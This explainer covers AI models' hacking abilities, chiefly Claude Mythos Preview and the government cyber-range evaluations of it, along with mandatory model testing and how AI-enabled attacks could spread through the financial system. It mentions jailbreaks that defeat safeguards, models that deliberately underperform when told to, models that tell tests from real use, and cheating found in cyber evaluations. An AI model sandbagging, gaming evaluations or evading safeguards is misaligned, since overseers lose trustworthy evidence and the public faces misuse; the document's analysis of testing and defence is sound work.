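# AI threats to the financial sector and national security, and the move toward mandatory model testing

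## What is model testing, and what would make it mandatory?

Model testing means examining an artificial intelligence (AI) model to find out what it can do, whether its safeguards work and how it behaves when it acts on its own. AI developers, independent research groups and government institutes all test models. Much of this work takes place before release, when a bad result can still change what reaches the public. Central banks and security agencies took up the subject in 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's AI law by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), attributes this to models having found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

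Model testing can be voluntary or required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of AI were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to legally require some practices.

### Models, agents and software flaws

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a complaint to a landlord, explain a tax form and write a computer program, whereas a narrow system might only filter spam. Frontier models are improving quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 the best completed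 over 40%. The 2025 figure is already out of date. A law about frontier models has to define which models it covers, for instance by the computing power used in training or by performance on a test, and each law does this differently.

An AI agent is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, with little human direction. A chatbot asked about trains to Leeds lists some, while an agent can also compare the fares, fill in the booking form and pay. Both may use the same model, but the agent also has software, called a scaffold, that connects the model to a web browser or command line and lets it work through a job in stages. Testers who try a model only in a chat window can therefore underestimate what it can do. According to the AI Security Institute, the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised the average success rate on one public set of programming problems by almost 40%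 over the strongest model with minimal scaffolding.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model, and pre-deployment testing is evaluation before release. In a simple evaluation of hacking skill, testers hide a short piece of text on a practice computer, tell the model to find it, and count how many of ten attempts succeed. An audit, by contrast, is a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard, and auditors might spend weeks examining a company's records without running its model.

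Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. For example, a developer can train a model to decline when a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email. Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, or an identity check before a customer can use more sensitive functions. A user who gets past safeguards with a cleverly worded request has "jailbroken" the model.

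The remaining terms come from computer security. For example, a banking app might display a balance whenever it receives an account number, without checking that the account belongs to the person who has logged in. The missing check is a vulnerability. A short program that feeds the app one account number after another and copies the balances is an exploit. The update that adds the check is a patch, and it protects only the copies of the software on which someone installs it. If a thief notices the missing check before the app's maker does, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The US government's definition, in NIST's *zero day attack*, also covers hardware flaws. A model that is good at finding missing checks is equally useful to the maker and the thief, so testers cannot sort hacking skills neatly into good and bad.

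### What a test can examine

Safeguards get in the way when testers want to measure a model's capabilities, because a refusal to answer doesn't show what the model can do. Developers therefore frequently give the main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 statement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The American developer Anthropic has released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Both have the same underlying ability, but an ill-intentioned customer would pose a greater danger with Mythos 5.

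Testing the safeguards means acting as that customer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body within the science department, has experts try to break through them and measures how much effort it takes. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found that the effort differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart. It also found a way through the safeguards of every system it had tested. This evidence suggests that safeguards are better described by the effort needed to defeat them than by a pass or a fail.

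Researchers call the way a model behaves when left to act its propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it "tends" to do. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a program pass its checks. A capable agent could either repair the program or delete the checks, and its propensity is which of these it tends to do. AISI found that some models could deliberately underperform in an evaluation when testers told them to, but it had no evidence that any model released up to October 2025 had attempted this spontaneously.

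Propensity is the hardest of these to establish, because testers see only the situations a test creates, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Judgements about propensity can also change later. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own conduct as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

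The claim that a model "passed its tests" therefore means little unless we know which tests. Officials who fear that criminals will use a model need evidence about its capabilities and safeguards, while those who fear that an agent will leave its test environment and enter someone else's network need evidence about its propensity to do so. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a voluntary American framework for testing hacking capabilities. A good result under that framework would leave other questions open.

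### Degrees of obligation

Compulsion comes in degrees. The table arranges them as a ladder, from the weakest duty to the strongest.

| Degree of obligation | Who carries out the test | Who sees the result | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by choice | The developer, or whomever it invites | Whomever the developer chooses | No |
| Duty to test and publish | The developer | The public, at least in outline | No |
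| Duty to accept an outside check | An independent evaluator | The developer, and others if the law so provides | No |
| Duty to give a government agency access | The agency | The agency | No |
| Government power over release | The agency, or an evaluator it accepts | The agency | Yes, or it can delay it |

Government testing of AI models can still be voluntary. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, all under agreements with developers. Rozen (2026) reported in *Trump signs AI executive order amid security fears* that in June President Trump directed several departments to seek agreements giving the government up to 30 days with a model before its wider release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, sets the classified threshold of hacking ability that brings a model within this scheme, but developers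 may decline to take part.

California's law comes closest to a duty to test and publish. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain some power to verify the companies' claims. Publication alone is weak because the developer designs and grades its own tests. A duty to accept an outside check is meant to fix that. Developers already invite some outside checks. For example, the research non-profit METR tested Claude Fable 5.1 and, by Anthropic's account, reached findings consistent with the company's own on how far the model could speed up AI research. A law requiring outside checks would stop developers from skipping them or choosing a more lenient evaluator. It would also have to settle how much the evaluator may see, since an evaluator with only the public version of a model can establish far less than one with the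 company's internal records.

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so its access is not guaranteed, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They cite press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

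The strictest form of mandatory testing requires a developer to get the government's consent before releasing a model, much as a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a medicine. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentioned reports in May that the Trump administration was considering such "pre-clearance" for new models, but the order that followed in June asked only for voluntary tests. Unlike weaker requirements, pre-clearance means somebody has to decide in advance, or at least defend afterwards, how bad a test result must be to keep a model off the market. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models had about the same hacking ability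 as closed frontier models released only four to seven months earlier.

Politicians, companies and journalists use "mandatory testing" for everything on this ladder except testing by choice. One person may therefore use the phrase to defend a duty to publish while another uses it to attack a licensing system, even though the two might well agree on an actual bill. A law can also skip lower rungs. For example, legislators could give an agency access to models and let it keep every result secret. For any proposal, it is useful to ask who must test, who sees the result and whether anyone can block the release.

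A recent speech shows how easily voluntary and compulsory testing can be confused. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, urged developers to open their laboratories and technologies to testing. In the same speech she spoke of the need "not to wait to be compelled", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. She was appealing for voluntary testing, but by the next day an interviewer was asking a British minister whether the law could force it.

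### Testing models and testing banks

Banks also use the word "testing" for two activities that should not be confused with the examination of a frontier model. In model testing, a government institute might examine whether a new frontier model can break into computer networks, and any legal duty falls on the model's developer. In a threat-led penetration test, a bank authorises a team to attack its live systems as a known criminal group would. This tests the bank, including its staff and its ability to notice an intruder. In model validation, the bank's own specialists might check whether the formula it uses to decide on loans correctly predicts which borrowers will default, but the "model" here may be a few pages of statistics built for a single job.

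These activities partly overlap. Penetration testers can use AI systems as the attackers, and a bank that uses a frontier model to answer customers has to validate something it did not build and cannot fully inspect. Still, the results of one activity do not carry over to another. A bank that has withstood a team of human attackers has learned little about whether it could withstand the same team equipped with a much stronger model, and an evaluation on a practice network cannot show whether a particular bank has installed its patches.

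The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the financial authorities of the G20 countries, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks to the UK financial system. Both are concerned with systemic risk, which in finance means the risk that trouble in one place disrupts the whole financial system and harms the economy. The European Union's AI law uses the same term for risks specific to the most powerful general-purpose models.

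CAISI and AISI, by contrast, examine models and do not supervise banks. CAISI's remit covers unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. It also includes representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That page uses the centre's new name. The Commerce Department has been changing its terminology since a presidential order of 29 September 2026 replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, but the older abbreviation is still in use.

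### Is the risk real, and would compulsory testing reduce it?

Arguments about mandatory testing mix the question of whether the risk is real with the question of whether compulsory testing would reduce it. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds, the minister who had to answer for Metreweli's speech, took a position on each. LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation* quotes him calling some recent warnings about AI "fairly hyperbolic". Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports his objection to a testing law, which is that if Britain forced foreign developers to submit to tests, it might lose access to their models. That objection would apply even if the warnings were not exaggerated.

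A person may also think the danger is grave but expect little from a national law, because they believe that tests miss things or that the dangerous model will come from abroad. Someone else may be quite unsure about the danger and want mandatory testing in order to find out. Ziosi and colleagues make a partly similar case for California's law. They argue that legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed, so a duty to produce evidence is worth having before anyone knows what the evidence will be.

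## What did Claude Mythos show about AI and hacking?

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release. Anthropic (2026) said that AI could now outdo all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. AISI says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

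Glasswing's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. About 50 organisations had access at the start, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) offered access to about 150 more on 2 June.

Anthropic's position on wider release changed quickly. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a Mythos-class model. Eleven days later, Anthropic promised models of that class to all customers within weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026). On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners; other customers get the more restricted Claude Fable 5. The research organisation Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview in *Are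 Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On one set of simulated attacks, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

To break into software, an attacker has to find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it. Earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about exploit writing, because Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the parts of an attack and then assemble a complete one.

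### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and experiment. Many copies of the model worked at once on different files, and another copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The researchers concentrated on zero-days, flaws nobody had found before, because a model cannot have memorised them, whereas a good score on known flaws may partly reflect memory.

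The model found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser, and serious weaknesses in widely used cryptography software. The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, video software that researchers have tested unusually heavily. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings.

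Outsiders could not easily check the total. Mythos Preview had rated thousands of its findings as high or critical, the two most serious grades, but human contractors had reviewed only 198 reports by then, agreeing exactly with the model's rating on 89% of them. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some reports. Once a report is released, anyone can compare it with its fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had it in April, but a match does not prove that the flaw is real.

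The exploit results differed more sharply from those of earlier models. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6, its model from February, a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. They had left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that contains the damage when part of the browser fails, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. In another test, Mythos Preview picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 known ones in Linux, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded.

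Mythos Preview could not break into a Linux machine remotely through the flaws it had found, even after several thousand scans. It also found a flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a complete exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this, and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, other developers could produce a model capable of hacking while only trying to make it better at programming.

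### What AISI and CAISI measured

AISI, which tests AI models for the British government, had its own access to Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, begins with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures how much computing a test allows.

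A capture-the-flag exercise tests one skill, while a real intrusion may involve dozens of steps on many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and requires a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

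These scores partly depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven earlier models on the same two ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same number of completed steps, with no sign of levelling off. In separate work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. An attacker with more money than the testers could therefore get further than the published scores suggest.

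The scores also depend on which version of the model the testers have. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Epoch AI says Glasswing partners were using this stronger version. AISI's first published figures therefore understated the abilities of the model Anthropic had already shared with those partners.

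CAISI's figures come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report that compares a Chinese open-weight model with American ones. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and scores how far the model gets towards a full exploit. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. On capture-the-flag problems, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 71% to 66%, a gap small enough to be chance. So the American results also show Mythos Preview ahead in writing exploits, but with no clear lead in hacking puzzles generally.

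### From April to December

AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* requires 80% reliability and limits models to a modest 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would make it almost three times as long after a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which would make the horizon almost six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this faster trend.

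The exact rate is uncertain. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

Other groups have found a similar pace using different tasks, so the trend is less likely to come from AISI's choice of problems. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software work.

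By the summer, several companies had models that could finish The Last Ones. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release as an open-weight model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the range once in ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Four publicly released closed models had already finished the range. Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about half of the flaws.

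Meanwhile, AISI had been building harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. The hardest, "Zero Energy", imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken control of the research network in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

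The range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models devised and tested their own methods of attack, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

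| AISI range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Finished 1 of 10 attempts |
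| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished every completed run |

AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the table cannot show how Mythos 5 would compare with them.

### How much did Mythos change?

Some critics suspected that Anthropic's claims about the model were marketing. The company stood to gain from describing its product as uniquely powerful, and it announced plans to go public the day before it expanded Glasswing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) accepted that the model was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

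The severity ratings give this suspicion some support. By late May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview considered high or critical. Anthropic reported that 91% were real but only 62% were high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but these ratings come from Anthropic's public records. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202.

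It seems fair, then, to discount Anthropic's early counts of "serious" flaws by a third or more. The evidence that the model can write exploits is much stronger, because AISI and CAISI measured this themselves and do not sell the model. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which concern exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a wide margin of error of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of that trend. Epoch AI says that people who saw no difference between the two models were often comparing GPT-5.5 with the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

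Another objection is that lesser models could have found the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. VulnCheck noted that AISLE had also found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when they received reports of five vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview. Only one proved genuine, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools had.

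Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the increase may partly reflect how much was spent on searching rather than Mythos's ability. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and an older model might also have found many vulnerabilities in a search on that scale. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

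This objection is a good one when it comes to finding flaws, but it does not explain why Opus 4.6 could write only two Firefox exploits when Mythos Preview wrote 181. An attacker has to both find and exploit a flaw, while a defender can often repair one without exploiting it. The exploit results therefore matter more in deciding whether to release a model. The evidence on finding flaws is a reason not to rely on Glasswing alone, since attackers could still search for flaws with many other models when Mythos Preview was withheld.

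Some of the criticism that the test networks were too easy came from AISI itself. The Last Ones, one of the test networks, had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. So in April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. In July AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason not to treat a score as a pure measure of skill.

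Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Zero Energy, which had automated protection on its machines and no planted route, yet two models still got through. But nobody was watching the network, AISI had switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

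The tests were also easier for the models because their cyber safeguards were disabled. The results therefore describe what a customer could do after getting past the safeguards, or what a thief could do with a stolen copy. An ordinary user of GPT-6.2 Astra should get much less help. On the other hand, AISI did not measure how much more the models could do with a skilled person directing them.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

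The same skills help defenders. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser after testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and considered its rate of false alarms lower than that of human testers. Engineers at AISI, which is part of the British government, used frontier models to look for unsafe settings in the institute's own research platform.

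Open-source software has been much slower to benefit. Companies depend on it heavily, but volunteers often maintain it, and somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and persuade people to install it. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The running count that Anthropic (2026) publishes, which also includes flaws found by its other models, had reached these figures by 2 November:

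| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models suspected a flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers patched it | 629 |

The maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed total also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may never fix. Garrity reports that maintainers had fixed at least 18 flaws before Anthropic told them.

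Companies can fix their own code faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a commercially available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Most of the delay in open-source software therefore seems to come from a shortage of people to check and fix flaws, and a model that is better at finding flaws makes that shortage worse. AI can also write patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust them.

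Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Within about four months of the announcement, several other models could finish the range that only Mythos Preview had finished in April, so by that measure the head start was short. By November, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unfixed.

A patch can help attackers at first, because it shows them where the flaw was before everyone has installed the patch. Mythos Preview turned one publicly known Linux flaw into a working exploit in under a day, for less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually, once developers can use it to remove flaws before releasing their software, but think attackers could have the advantage in the meantime. In December, the NCSC advised dealing with vulnerabilities in systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days.

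## How could AI-enabled attacks endanger the whole financial system?

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of America's largest banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. They wanted to make sure the banks understood the risks from such models and were taking precautions, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Regulators class all the summoned banks as systemically important, meaning their stability matters to the global financial system. The Trump administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, but some of the sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about systemic risk rather than that dispute.

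None of the examples Anthropic had published concerned a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser attack that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

Mythos also dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank the following week, where officials had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* quotes Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, calling the model "a very serious challenge for all of us". Large American banks were already trying the model, but several European regulators and executives had no access to it and so could not judge how serious the challenge was. One European banker said it was too early to know whether Anthropic's claims were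 true.

Government testers have since confirmed much of what Anthropic said about the model's hacking skill. But a model that can break into one bank does not necessarily threaten the financial system, because banks suffer attacks constantly and the damage rarely spreads.

### From a software flaw to a financial crisis

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF paper (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), argues that the main danger is scale, not new kinds of attack. Banks use the same operating systems, cloud companies and open-source components, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one of these may be able to use it against many banks quickly.

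Suppose a dozen banks use the same program to exchange files, and an attacker's AI agent finds a flaw in it and writes an exploit. The exploit works at every bank that has not patched the program. The attacker gets into all twelve overnight and disables the computers that send payments.

In the morning, other banks are waiting for money from those twelve. One of them expects $2 billion, which it had planned to use for its own payments that afternoon. It doesn't know whether the money will come, so it holds on to its cash, which economists call liquidity hoarding. This is prudent for the bank, but the banks it was due to pay now have the same problem. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, recall that payment coordination broke down after the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged the buildings and communications of many banks in lower Manhattan.

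The last step is a loss of confidence. Customers may not know which banks the attacker has reached, and may withdraw money from healthy ones. Where an attack has made accounts inaccessible, the run may be weaker than an ordinary one, because customers gain nothing by rushing to withdraw. Banks that run short of cash may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers prices and causes losses for others who hold the same assets. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) lists such "fire sales" among the possible results if an attack hits several institutions at once, and warns that extreme losses could raise doubts about whether banks are solvent.

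The danger to the financial system depends largely on what an attacker does once inside a bank. Stealing customer data is costly for the bank but leaves it able to make payments. Disabling the bank's systems stops its payments until it restores those systems. Altering its records can be worse, because a bank that cannot trust its own balances may have to rebuild them before it pays anyone. Payments in the main American system are final, so the bank could not simply pay and correct mistakes later.

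This sequence could stop at any step. Banks may patch the flaw in time or confine the intruder to a few machines, and a central bank can lend to banks that run short of cash. AI makes the most difference at the beginning, where it helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster and lets one attacker run many intrusions at once.

### The race to patch

Three things make banks slow to patch. Many still depend on old systems, some of which their makers no longer update. Banks also strictly control changes to important systems, testing updates on a copy first and often waiting for a quiet period to install them, because a faulty update can stop payments just as an attacker can. Finally, a bank cannot patch software that a supplier runs for it, and may not know that the software contains the flawed component. Adrian and colleagues add that smaller suppliers of custom financial software can be slow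 to issue patches, a particular problem in poorer countries, where banks rely on them more.

A bank that takes 14 days to test and install a patch will finish in time if attackers need 60 days to turn a newly published flaw into an exploit. If attackers need only one day, the bank is exposed for 13 days, and so is every other bank on a similar schedule. To patch within a day, the bank would have to give up most of its testing.

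Attackers are getting faster. Adrian and colleagues show that, among flaws that attackers exploit, the average time from publication to the first confirmed attack has fallen sharply since 2018, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication has grown. Most flaws are never exploited. The security company CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, reports that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network, 65% less than a year earlier. Much of this happened before Mythos, so frontier models are speeding up an existing trend.

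Banks also have more software flaws to patch. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, counted newly published flaws with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. These averaged about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day in the seven weeks after 1 April 2026. Part of the rise is because the software industry has grown and more people are looking for flaws.

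The same bulletin estimates that a full chain of attack steps uses about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest ones. These costs are per attempt, and a cheap model may fail every time. Mythos Preview completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network in three of its first ten attempts, so each success would have cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000, which is still very little for a criminal group hoping to extort millions.

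Defenders can use the same models, but they have to protect every system all the time, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that cheaper tools could favour attackers even if both sides adopt them equally fast.

In May, Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, issued a joint statement to financial firms. They told firms to fix flaws faster and more often, using automation where suitable, while managing the operational risks of doing so, according to RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules*. The FCA page with the statement also advises firms to consider AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks. A bank that fixes flaws faster will probably install some bad updates. Whether faster fixes are worth that risk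 depends on how likely an attack has become, which nobody has measured well.

Much of banks' specialised software is closed-source, which still protects them because attackers cannot read its code as easily as open-source code. This protection does not extend to the open-source components in banks' other systems, and the IMF expects it to weaken quickly as models improve and spread.

### Why shared suppliers matter so much

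Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance of a severe outage in any year. If the outages are independent, so that one bank's outage doesn't change the chance of another's, how likely is it that at least five banks have one in the same year?

The chance that five particular banks have an outage and the other five do not is 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵, or about 3 in a billion. There are 252 ways to choose five banks out of ten, so the chance that exactly five have an outage is about 7 in 10 million. Adding the chances of six or more outages hardly changes this figure.

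Now suppose all ten banks also depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance each year of a failure that takes them all down. The chance that at least five banks go down in a year rises to about 1 in 100, more than 13,000 times what it was, although each bank's own risk rises only from 2% to just under 3%. The ten outages would also begin at the same moment, while independent outages in the same year would probably be weeks or months apart.

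The supplier might even be safer than the banks. Suppose each bank could cut its own risk from 2% to 1% by handing all its systems to the supplier. Every bank would have good reason to do so, but the chance of losing all ten together would still be 1 in 100. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see each bank's risk fall and miss the risk of losing them all at once.

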